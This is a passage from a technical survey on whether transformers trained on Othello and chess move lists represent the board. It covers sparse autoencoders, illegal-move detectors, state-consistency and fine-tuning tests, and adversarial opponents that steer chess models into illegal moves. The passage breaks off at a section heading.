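Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is meant to find a network's concepts without any labels. It approximates each activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and the numbers $f_i(x)$, called features, are mostly zero. Its training rewards accurate approximations and penalises large or numerous active features. Othello is a useful test of the method because researchers already know that the squares of the board are there to be found.

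Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*, ran this test with 1,024 features. They checked whether any single feature could detect a given fact, such as "D3 is empty", and measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random example where the fact is true than to a random example where it is false:

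$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\text{score}(\text{true example}) > \text{score}(\text{false example})\big),$$

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure doesn't require choosing a threshold above which the detector reports the fact.

Linear probes detected 180 facts about the board with an AUROC above 0.9, but only nine features of the sparse autoencoder exceeded 0.9. All nine detected empty squares, which requires no knowledge of flips. When Huben and colleagues used earlier layers and dropped a restriction on the autoencoder's weights, the number of features above 0.9 rose to 33.

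The network they studied was weak. They had trained it on only 640,000 games, and 5% of its predictions were illegal. But another group replied that it had found very similar results with Li and colleagues' original network. A more interesting objection is that it may be wrong to expect a separate feature for each square. If each square's contents had their own feature, about 64 features would be active in every position. Since the training penalises active features, a single feature for a common run of discs may incur a smaller penalty than several features for single squares.

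*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures that help distinguish these possibilities. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each fact. Reconstruction identifies the facts that each feature implies with at least 95% precision, then uses all the active features together to rebuild the board in new games. Neither measure counts empty squares. The table gives the best results for each method.

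| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Features that stand for combinations of discs would produce high reconstruction with modest coverage. Suppose three features each detect a different arrangement that includes "D4 is mine", and each arrangement accounts for a third of the positions where that is true. Each feature is always right when it fires but misses two thirds of those positions, so its F1 score is 0.5. Together, the three find every one. The autoencoder's features therefore represent most of the board, including the colours of the discs, but not with one feature per fact.

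The published Othello coverage score of 0.52 may also be too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the benchmark leaves out the 64 facts about empty squares but still divides by all 192, so the highest possible score is 0.667. If the 0.52 was calculated this way, it is equivalent to 0.78 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The probes' score of 0.99 is above that 0.667 maximum, so it must have been calculated differently, which makes it hard to compare with the coverage score.

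Newer designs have not clearly improved on these results. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no significant difference between its design and four others on this benchmark when about 150 or fewer features were active at once. The design can matter more when more features are active. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on Othello with roughly 180 to 260 active features and found reconstruction scores ranging from 0.46 to 0.94.

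*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) nevertheless favours sparse autoencoders over linear probes, on the grounds that they separate the network's features better. Its autoencoders found fixed properties such as the edges of the board in early layers and changes to the discs in deeper ones. This doesn't conflict with the benchmark, because probes are better at reading facts that a researcher has specified, while an autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for.

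In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) used decision trees to describe sparse features in a network trained on a 6×6 board. The features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. With transcoders replacing MLPs, the network kept at least 99.3% accuracy on legal moves, compared with 99.62% originally. Decision trees described 58.1% of the features in layer 0 almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but only 1.8% in layer 5.

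Singh and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6. The two results are hard to compare because the boards, units and standards all differ, and an $R^2$ of 0.7 is a much less demanding standard than an F1 score of 0.99. The results also depend on which yes-or-no questions the trees can use. Zhang found that even a more powerful classifier could not adequately describe 13% to 20% of features using the questions provided. Some features that look too complex for a rule may be simple to describe once the right question is added.

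### Detecting moves that break the rules

Most of this work concerns the board at a single moment, but the rules of Othello also determine how one board leads to the next. Cao and colleagues tested whether the internal board follows the flipping rule. In 1,000 positions, they compared a legal move that flips a particular disc with a legal move that does not. The probe's raw score for "mine" minus its score for "yours" on that square differed by an average of 14.0 between the two moves, which is about the difference between 1,000-to-1 odds for one owner and 1,000-to-1 odds for the other. So the internal board changes as the update rule $U$ requires, whatever mixture of heuristics produces the change.

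They also examined what happens in the network after an illegal move. In each legal game, they replaced one move with one that went to an occupied square, flanked no discs, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activations after layer 5 separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe sorted moves into four groups, legal moves and the three kinds of violation, and was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though these should be the easiest violation to recognise.

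These probes were trained on labelled examples of illegal moves, whereas Othello-GPT's training data contained no illegal moves. Their results show that illegal moves change the network's activations in consistent ways, but not that the network classifies moves as illegal or uses such a classification.

Cao and colleagues' second detector needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the residual stream after layer 5 changes from one move to the next,

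$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $z_t$ is the residual stream at move $t$. It then compares this step with the usual step at the same point in legal games. Steps tend to be unusually short after an illegal move, so the detector compares the four steps from the suspected move onwards with the four before it. Its AUROC was about 0.68, which means that a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one 68% of the time. It did better on moves that flank nothing (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60).

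When Cao and colleagues measured the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder instead, the AUROC rose to about 0.75. This was the highest score among eight designs, all tested on the same 500 games, so it may be slightly too high. They have not tested whether changing the step length would make the network more or less likely to break a rule.

Neither figure is good enough for a practical alarm, because illegal moves are so rare. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT play 1,000 complete games, choosing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities. This produces more illegal moves than always taking the top prediction, but 885 of the games were entirely legal, and a first illegal move occurred about once in every 500 moves. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for the residual stream, the detector catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones. If it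 performed equally well on these games, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

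## Whether the same board is treated as the same, and reused on new tasks

Probes, edits and counts of legal moves all test a model on one transcript at a time. If a model works from the board, it should respond to a position in the same way whatever moves led to it, but these methods do not check whether it does.

In chess, 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Nc3 and 1.Nc3 Nf6 2.Nf3 lead to the same position, with White knights on c3 and f3 and a Black knight on f6. A model that works from the position should therefore allow the same moves after both orders, for the rest of the game. If White's second move in the first game is Na3 instead, the board is different but Black still has the same 22 legal moves, so a test of the next move cannot show whether a model distinguishes the two boards. A test of a longer continuation can show this, because after 2...e6 the move 3.Nd5 is legal with a knight on c3 but illegal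 with a knight on a3.

### Comparing continuations

Vafa and colleagues, whose Connect-4 example showed that a high rate of legal moves can mean little, turned this idea into a test. It draws on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Under the theorem, two move sequences lead to different states if some continuation is legal after one but not the other. The test uses only the model's output probabilities, not its activations.

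A trained network gives every move a nonzero probability, so the test needs a rule for which moves count as allowed. Vafa and colleagues say the model accepts a continuation if it gives each move in it a probability above a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, given the moves before it. Let $\mathcal{C}(B)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from board $B$, and $\mathcal{C}_m(s)$ the set that the model accepts after transcript $s$.

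If transcripts $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to boards $B_1$ and $B_2$, the boundary $\partial(B_1, B_2)$ is the set of continuations that are legal from $B_1$ but become illegal from $B_2$ at their last move. In the chess example, "e6 Nd5" is on the boundary, but "e6 Nd5 h6" is not, because it already becomes illegal at Nd5. The model's boundary, $\partial_m(s_1, s_2)$, is defined the same way, using the continuations the model accepts.

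Compression precision uses pairs of transcripts, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to the same board. The true boundary is empty, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 if the model accepts any continuation after $s_1$ that it rejects after $s_2$.

The other two scores use pairs that lead to different boards:

$$\text{distinction precision} = \frac{|\partial_m(s_1,s_2) \cap (\mathcal{C}(B_1) \setminus \mathcal{C}(B_2))|}{|\partial_m(s_1,s_2)|},$$

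$$\text{distinction recall} = \frac{|\partial(B_1,B_2) \cap (\mathcal{C}_m(s_1) \setminus \mathcal{C}_m(s_2))|}{|\partial(B_1,B_2)|}.$$

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. A chess model loses recall if it accepts "e6 Nd5" with the knight on either square, or if it rejects it in both cases. The blind Connect-4 model accepts every continuation from every position, so its recall is zero.

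An Othello game has too many possible continuations to list, so Vafa and colleagues sample them. To measure compression, they draw 30 complete continuations from the model after $s_1$ and check that every move in them is also above the threshold after $s_2$. With about 50 moves left, each pair gets about 1,500 checks, and a single failure gives the pair a score of 0. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, fewer than one pair in a thousand would pass.

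### Othello scores and detours

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model scored 0.98 on the compression test, close to perfect. Because the test is so strict, this is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on the board and hardly at all on the order of the moves. The championship model failed the test on essentially every pair.

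The sampling makes the test less demanding in other ways. The pairs for compression come from 1,000 random games, and each board has to occur in at least two of them. Random games rarely reach the same board after the first few moves, so the shared boards must be mostly from openings, although the continuations run to the end of the game. For distinction, the two boards only need to be reached after the same number of moves. Most such boards probably differ in which squares are occupied, so the next move alone would often be enough to tell them apart. Boards that look different but allow the same moves for several turns are the hardest cases, and they are likely to be rare in the sample.

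Vafa and colleagues also ran a test that needs no threshold. The model chooses its own moves through a game, but each turn has some chance of a detour, which replaces the model's choice with another legal move. The replacement is either picked at random (a random detour) or is the legal move that the model ranks lowest (an adversarial detour). The table gives the share of games that the model completed without an illegal move.

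| Chance of a detour at each move | Championship, random | Championship, adversarial | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At a detour rate of 1%, about 55% of 60-move games would have no detour. If the championship model completed all of those games legally, as it did at 0%, it made an illegal move in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the games with at least one detour.

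The perfect score at 0% seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that 5.17% of this model's top predictions are illegal in held-out games. At that rate, it would complete only about 4% of 60-move games without an illegal move. The model probably scores perfectly because always playing its own top choice keeps it in very familiar positions, and it may even play the same game every time.

This comparison also qualifies Vafa and colleagues' claim that the two models perform similarly on the older tests, since the synthetic model's error rate is only 0.01%. The championship model's usual error rate is enough to explain its results at a detour rate of 10%, but not at 50%. At 50%, the model chooses only half the moves, so its usual error rate would leave about a fifth of games intact, but almost none survived. Detours therefore reveal an additional weakness in unfamiliar positions.

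Balogh and Jelasity found that adversarial detours were about as effective as random moves against chess models, but attacks aimed directly at causing an illegal move were much stronger. A model that survives detours, as the synthetic model did, may therefore still fail in legal games designed to defeat it.

### A taxi model with a good probe score and a bad map

A model can also do much better than the championship model on the older tests and still fail the compression test. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Nearly all the turns predicted by the model trained on random walks were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the model's compression precision was only 0.50. Its precision was 1.00 when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so its inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations.

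They then drew the street map implied by the model's routes, using real streets wherever possible. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and links that would have to pass over other streets. Random errors do not explain this, because adding them at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan. The current location can therefore be read accurately from a model even when its representation of how locations connect is incoherent.

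### How much depends on the threshold

Balogh and Jelasity call the probability threshold ad hoc, and the taxi results show how much it can matter. These are the random-walk model's scores at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
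| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A very low threshold accepts almost everything, so the model treats matching states alike but no longer tells different states apart. Vafa and colleagues note that no threshold gives perfect scores and conclude that the model is incoherent at all of them. Their conclusion is fair, but a compression precision of 0.79 suggests a much milder problem than 0.46 does. They published this comparison for the taxi models but not for Othello.

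The choice of threshold should hardly matter for the synthetic Othello model. Its ideal prediction gives every legal move equal probability, and that probability is well above 1% because no Othello position has anywhere near 100 legal moves.

The championship model is more vulnerable. Training on strong play does little to teach a network to separate illegal moves from bad ones, as Balogh and Jelasity also point out, so the probability of a legal blunder may fall below 1% even if the network represents the board perfectly. Two move orders may also lead to the same board but be typical of human players of different strengths, and a network can learn to estimate a player's strength, as Chess-GPT did. A good predictor of human games should therefore give somewhat different probabilities after the two orders. Any such difference could push a move across the threshold, and the test would count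 it as a failure to recognise the board.

So the compression score of 0.00 is weak evidence about the championship model's board. The detours are better evidence because they test only whether the model's top choice is legal, and training on strong play should not make a network rank an illegal move above every legal one. The model's failures on the detours might still come from the small number of championship games, which gave it few examples of what is legal in unusual positions.

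Balogh and Jelasity also object to the standard of recovering every legal continuation. They cite E. Mark Gold's result that no method can learn to do this from examples alone, even for simple formal languages, whereas learning to produce only legal continuations is possible under reasonable assumptions. But Gold's result applies to learners that must handle any language in a broad class, so it doesn't prevent a network from learning one particular game well. The synthetic model's recall of 1.00 suggests that it nearly did.

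When the true probabilities are known, a researcher can avoid the threshold altogether. Chawla and colleagues score their Othello networks with

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)},$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of next moves after transcript $s$, $Q$ is the network's prediction and $U$ gives every move the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a random guess scores 0. This works for random games because the rules determine $P$. No such formula exists for human play. The measure also looks only one move ahead and does not compare different routes to the same board.

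### Fine-tuning on arbitrary labels

A model might treat matching boards alike when it predicts moves but not use the board for any other task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a small new dataset. A few examples fit many possible rules, so the network has to extrapolate, and the way it tends to do so is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned to represent transcripts as boards should give the same answer for transcripts that lead to the same board.

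They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all transcripts leading to the same board had the same label. They made 100 datasets of this kind with 100 examples each, fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each one, and had every copy label transcripts outside its dataset. If $\hat{y}(s)$ is the label that a copy gives to transcript $s$, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{y}(s_1) = \hat{y}(s_2) \mid \text{same board}\big),$$

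$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{y}(s_1) = \hat{y}(s_2) \mid \text{different boards}\big).$$

R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is high if transcripts with the same board get the same label. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is high if the labels of different boards are unrelated. Both scores are necessary because a network that labels everything 1 has a perfect R-IB without distinguishing any boards. Two unrelated labels agree half the time by chance, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

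Random transcripts would make the test too easy. They almost never share a board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well just by comparing lists of moves. The researchers therefore used all 210 legal orders of one set of ten opening moves. Cutting each order off after each move gave 2,100 transcripts. Comparing lists of moves is less useful on these transcripts, but the scores all come from a single family of openings.

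They tested five kinds of network, each with and without earlier training on 20 million Othello games. One was a transformer. The other four were two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which read a transcript in order and update a memory as they go. After training on games, every network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time.

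| Network | R-IB, no game training | R-IB, game training | D-IB, no game training | D-IB, game training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

None of the trained networks comes close to 1 on either score. If the rescaling is linear, the trained transformer gave two transcripts of the same board the same label about 85% of the time. Training it to predict Othello moves left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB.

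Both scores depend heavily on the number of examples. With 10 examples per dataset, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500, its R-IB was 0.578 and its D-IB was 0.853. A network that extrapolated by board should not become less consistent about identical boards as it sees more examples, so the fall in R-IB suggests that the transformer was partly fitting its labels to details of the individual transcripts. Those details are probably available to it, as they are in Othello-GPT's first layer.

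Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran the same test on a much simpler world, a short row of positions where each token means step left, step right or stay put. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Chang says the models had a fairly good bias towards the true state with two or three positions, but moved away from it as the number of positions grew.

### Tasks that depend on the board

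Random labels are an unusual task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three questions about the board that are more natural: whether there are more black or white discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. Each table cell shows accuracy without earlier training on games, then with it.

| Network | More black or white | Top or bottom half | Edges |
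|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5%, 79.2% | 80.6%, 85.6% | 81.6%, 96.4% |
| LSTM | 78.6%, 90.1% | 86.4%, 92.7% | 95.3%, 98.2% |
| Transformer | 75.4%, 95.6% | 85.5%, 96.5% | 96.7%, 99.6% |
| Mamba | 81.6%, 93.7% | 88.8%, 93.1% | 95.2%, 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1%, 97.0% | 89.1%, 97.6% | 96.9%, 99.5% |

Training on games helped every network on every task. The transformer made less than a fifth as many mistakes on the first question, which requires knowing the discs' colours as well as their positions. These results are hard to reconcile with Vafa, Chang and colleagues' statement that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

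They argue that the two sets of results agree, because networks with better inductive-bias scores also transfer better. As evidence, they report correlations between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three tasks, but leave out the sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives almost exactly these sizes, but they are negative, so accuracy tends to fall as the ratio rises. This is mainly because of the RNN that was not trained on games, which has by far the highest ratio, about 23, and some of the lowest accuracies. The correlations are still about −0.6 to −0.7 for the five networks that were trained on games. The inductive-bias scores therefore don't predict success on these tasks in the way the paper claims.

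The reason may be that D-IB penalises a sensible way of using the board. Suppose a network represents each square separately, as Othello-GPT's linear probes suggest, and fine-tuning learns a weighted sum of those squares. Two boards that differ by one disc will then usually get the same label. This is useful for counting discs, where similar boards tend to have similar answers. With random labels, similar boards have unrelated answers, but the network still tends to give them the same label, which lowers D-IB. This objection doesn't apply to R-IB, because any method that uses only the board should give identical boards identical labels.

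### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues propose that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next. The original training only rewards this, and many different boards allow the same moves. To test the idea, they split pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different legal moves, and calculated D-IB separately for each group.

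| Network with game training | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five networks were more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves, and the differences are statistically significant. But a network that grouped boards only by legal moves would score 0 in the first column, and none of the five is near 0. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, which would account for some of the difference.

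Another experiment supports the proposal more directly. When a network fine-tuned to output the whole board got squares wrong, the board it produced often still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

However, grouping by legal moves can explain only part of the results. Two transcripts that lead to the same board also have the same legal moves, so a network that grouped transcripts by legal moves would have a perfect R-IB. So would a network that grouped them only by which squares are occupied. The actual scores of 0.56 to 0.70 mean that the order of the moves still affected the labels.

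This is consistent with the near-perfect compression score of the synthetic Othello-GPT, because the networks and, more importantly, the tasks are different. A network can learn to ignore move order when predicting legal moves even though its activations still contain that order, and fine-tuning on a few arbitrary labels may make the network use it again.

### An unused board is not a missing one

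A poor result after fine-tuning can mean that the network doesn't represent the board, or that it does but fine-tuning failed to make use of the representation. For Othello, the second explanation is much more plausible, because linear probes read almost every square correctly from a similar transformer, and editing its representation of those squares changes the moves it predicts.

The same gap appears in other models. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, compared a linear probe on the language model Qwen3-4B with the model's own answers on the same test items. The probe detected whether a machine had a fault with an accuracy of 0.83. The model's answers were less accurate because it reported faults too often. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) points out that if a model can write out a chess position after a list of moves, this is strong evidence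 that it has tracked the position, but failure is inconclusive because the model may only have made a formatting mistake.

The fine-tuning results still matter despite this reply. Someone adapting a network to a new task needs it to use what it represents, so a representation that only a probe can recover is of limited help.

Failures on new tasks can also depend on how researchers set up the original training. The main example in the paper by Vafa, Chang and colleagues is a transformer that predicts planetary orbits very accurately. When they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the input format, which divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The model never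 learned accurately which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, so it could not reliably work out the distances on which the force depends.

Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to stop errors from building up. With these changes, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history, but developed representations of Newtonian forces when it was given only the most recent positions.

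The problem with tokens probably doesn't carry over to Othello, which has only 60 tokens and a board layout that Othello-GPT largely learns. The finding about history seems more relevant, since an Othello transformer can always look back at the full list of moves and doesn't have to reduce it to a board. But this probably isn't the main obstacle, because the recurrent networks, which have to compress the past into a running memory, had lower R-IB scores than the transformer after game training.

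Training a network to model the state directly can make it rely more on that state. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), some sequence models learned to model a Rubik's cube explicitly before or alongside learning to solve it, and others received only standard fine-tuning. Linear probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from the models with explicit training. The researchers then used the probes to overwrite the represented state with another that was equally far from the solution but shared no good next move with the original. The models with explicit training switched to a good move for the new state more often than the others did.

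## Chess games designed to make the model break the rules

Most tests of these models use games that people or random players would produce anyway. Balogh and Jelasity instead use opponents that steer a chess model towards an illegal move while playing only legal moves themselves. They want to know whether a model is sound, meaning that it never predicts an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. If $W(s)$ is the set of legal continuations of a transcript $s$, and $m(s)$ is the move the model chooses, soundness requires

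$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

One counterexample disproves soundness, but no practical number of successful games can prove it. A model can be sound even if it ignores most of the legal moves in a position, as long as the one it picks is legal. The definition needs no probability threshold, but it does depend on how the model picks its move. Balogh and Jelasity usually choose the most likely token at each step, and a model that is sound under that policy could still break a rule when tokens are sampled from its probabilities.

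### Twenty-four models and five opponents

All 24 models are 12-layer transformers with 86 million parameters that read UCI notation. Three of the six datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games played by the chess program Stockfish against other programs, and the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen used. No training game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

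Balogh and Jelasity trained four models on each dataset. One learns ordinary next-token prediction. Another learns to spread its probability evenly over all the legal tokens, so its training signal includes every legal move at each step. The other two use the same two objectives but are also trained to make the board state readable by a linear probe on the last layer. So only six of the 24 models learn from move lists alone.

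The model always plays Black. Each of its 1,000 games starts with ten moves from a training game, after which one of five opponents takes over as White.

| Opponent | Legal move it chooses |
|---|---|
| Illegal-move | The one after which some illegal reply is likeliest |
| Board-error | The one that makes the board probe most wrong |
| Detour | The one the model considers least likely |
| Random | Any, at random |
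| Model's own | The one the model considers most likely |

The illegal-move opponent tries every legal move $a$, looks up the model's probability for every illegal reply $b$, and plays

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa),$$

where $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability of $b$ after $s$ and $a$. Suppose White has three legal moves, and the likeliest illegal reply has a probability of 1% after the first, 4% after the second and 30% after the third. The opponent plays the third. If the model still answers legally, the opponent repeats the search on its next turn. It looks only one reply ahead and has no longer plan. Even so, it needs up to 35 seconds of computing per game, against one or two for the detour opponent.

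An opponent succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or announces the end of a game that isn't over.

### How often the opponents succeed

On ordinary test games, the twelve models trained on the three largest datasets play legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 models is sound. The table gives the share of games in which each opponent got the model to play an illegal move, for four of the models. The third column is for a model trained on all the legal moves, and the others are for next-token models.

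| Opponent | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 10 million random games, all legal moves | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move | 99.6% | 97.2% | 99.2% | about 39% |
| Board-error | 88.6% | 54.1% | 81.1% | about 6% |
| Detour | 94.6% | 51.6% | 90.2% | about 7% |
| Random | 95.4% | 67.3% | 87.4% | 10.7% |
| Model's own | 41.9% | 17.2% | 90.0% | 28.7% |

The illegal-move opponent beat each of the twelve models trained on random games at least 97% of the time. Occasional errors adding up over a long game can't explain this. The next-token model trained on 10 million random games makes an illegal move 0.14% of the time in test games. Its games against this opponent lasted about 52 moves after the opening, half of them its own, so at its usual rate it would have made an illegal move in about 4% of the games. Instead, it made one in 44.5% and wrongly announced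 that the game was over in another 50.2%.

Those false endings are real errors for a model trained on random games, because every game in that dataset runs until the rules end it. They are harder to judge for a model trained on human games. About 70% of the Lichess games stop early, usually because somebody resigned, so a model that predicts the end of the game in a lost position is predicting its data correctly. When the opponent played the moves the Lichess model ranked highest, the model predicted a false ending in 21.2% of games and made an illegal move in only 3.0%, so most of the 28.7% for that opponent is probably predicted resignations.

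Models trained on more games are harder to force into illegal moves, although the illegal-move opponent's success rate barely changes. Against next-token models trained on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games, it succeeded 99.6%, 99.9% and 97.2% of the time, but its games grew longer, lasting 21, 28 and 52 moves. The random opponent's success rate fell further, from 95.4% to 85.4% and then 67.3%.

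The pattern appears in more than one architecture. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more models with LLaMA, a newer transformer design, and these were slightly less sound overall. The illegal-move opponent succeeded in 65.9% of games against the LLaMA model trained by next-token prediction on the Lichess games.

### Games longer than any in training

Judging by the lengths of the games, training on all the legal moves does not seem to make a model worse, even though the weaker opponents succeed far more often against it. Against the illegal-move opponent, the model trained this way on 10 million random games lasted 81 moves on average, compared with 52 for the next-token model. Against the random opponent it lasted 131 moves, or 141 counting the ten opening moves, which is close to the limit of 150 in the training data. Once games pass this limit, the models suddenly become very unreliable.

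The random opponent's 87.4% success rate against that model should divide into illegal moves and false endings, but the paper reports only 6.2% and 5.6% for these. Games that ran past 150 moves probably make up most of the rest.

Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as evidence that the models lack an abstract board representation that works at any length, but the models might instead lose the board because of how they encode each move's place in the transcript. The GPT-2-type models learn a separate vector for each place in the input, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. The LLaMA models encode place differently, and some of them do predict legal moves beyond the limit, which Balogh and Jelasity also suspect is due to the encoding. So the failures after move 150 are weak evidence of how a model handles the board within the range it was trained on.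 The early failures against the illegal-move opponent are much better evidence.

### Random openings

The model trained on 16 million human games appears far more robust than the others. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was only because it stayed in familiar positions, since a model of competent play assigns most of its probability to a few sensible moves. They therefore replaced the ten familiar opening moves with random legal ones.

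| Opponent and training | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move, next token | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Illegal-move, next token and board | about 35% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 79.7% |
| Random, next token | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Random, next token and board | 7.5% | 22.1% | 27.2% | 34.3% |

After 60 random moves, an opponent that does no searching gets the model to make an illegal move in half its games. With familiar openings, a variant that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies succeeded in 48.1% of games, up from the original 39%.

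Game length may explain part of the contrast. From familiar openings, the Lichess model's games against the random opponent lasted about 50 moves, while games played by the model trained on 10 million random games lasted about 107. A model that has learned to win can checkmate a random player quickly, which leaves it fewer chances to break the rules. After a random opening it probably plays worse, as Chess-GPT does, and its games last longer. The paper doesn't report failures per move for these games, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from unfamiliar positions and how much from longer games.

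*Chess-World-Model* separates the effect of unfamiliar play from that of game length. For this benchmark, Benjamin Walker and Terry Lyons trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network to report the exact position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. The largest networks were fully correct 99.95% to 99.99% of the time on human games and 96.6% to 99.0% of the time on random games cut to the same lengths. On random games left at their natural, longer length, one of them fell to 61.2%. Unfamiliar play and extra length therefore each reduce accuracy, even in networks trained only to track the board. A single wrong counter makes the whole answer wrong, so some of the errors on long games may not involve the pieces.

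### A wrong board or a wrong rule

A model can make an illegal move because its representation of the board is wrong or because it misapplies the rules to a correct one. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types, and only two clearly point to a wrong board: moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. The most common errors were of other types. The models tried to move pieces that were blocked or could not answer a check, jumped over pieces, castled wrongly, or put the king next to the enemy king. They made these errors more often against the illegal-move opponent than against the weaker opponents. Models trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves, as did models trained on all the legal moves, whatever the dataset. Next-token models trained on the Stockfish and Lichess games had the most trouble with pawn moves.

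A model can make illegal moves on unusual boards even when it is given the position. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network that receives the position instead of the moves, so its errors cannot come from losing track of the game. Its moves were always legal on familiar positions. About 96% to 97% were legal when the starting pieces were shuffled, and 90.2% were legal on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. No opponent was searching for positions that cause illegal moves, and such a search might well find more of them.

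### Evidence that predictions ignore the probed board

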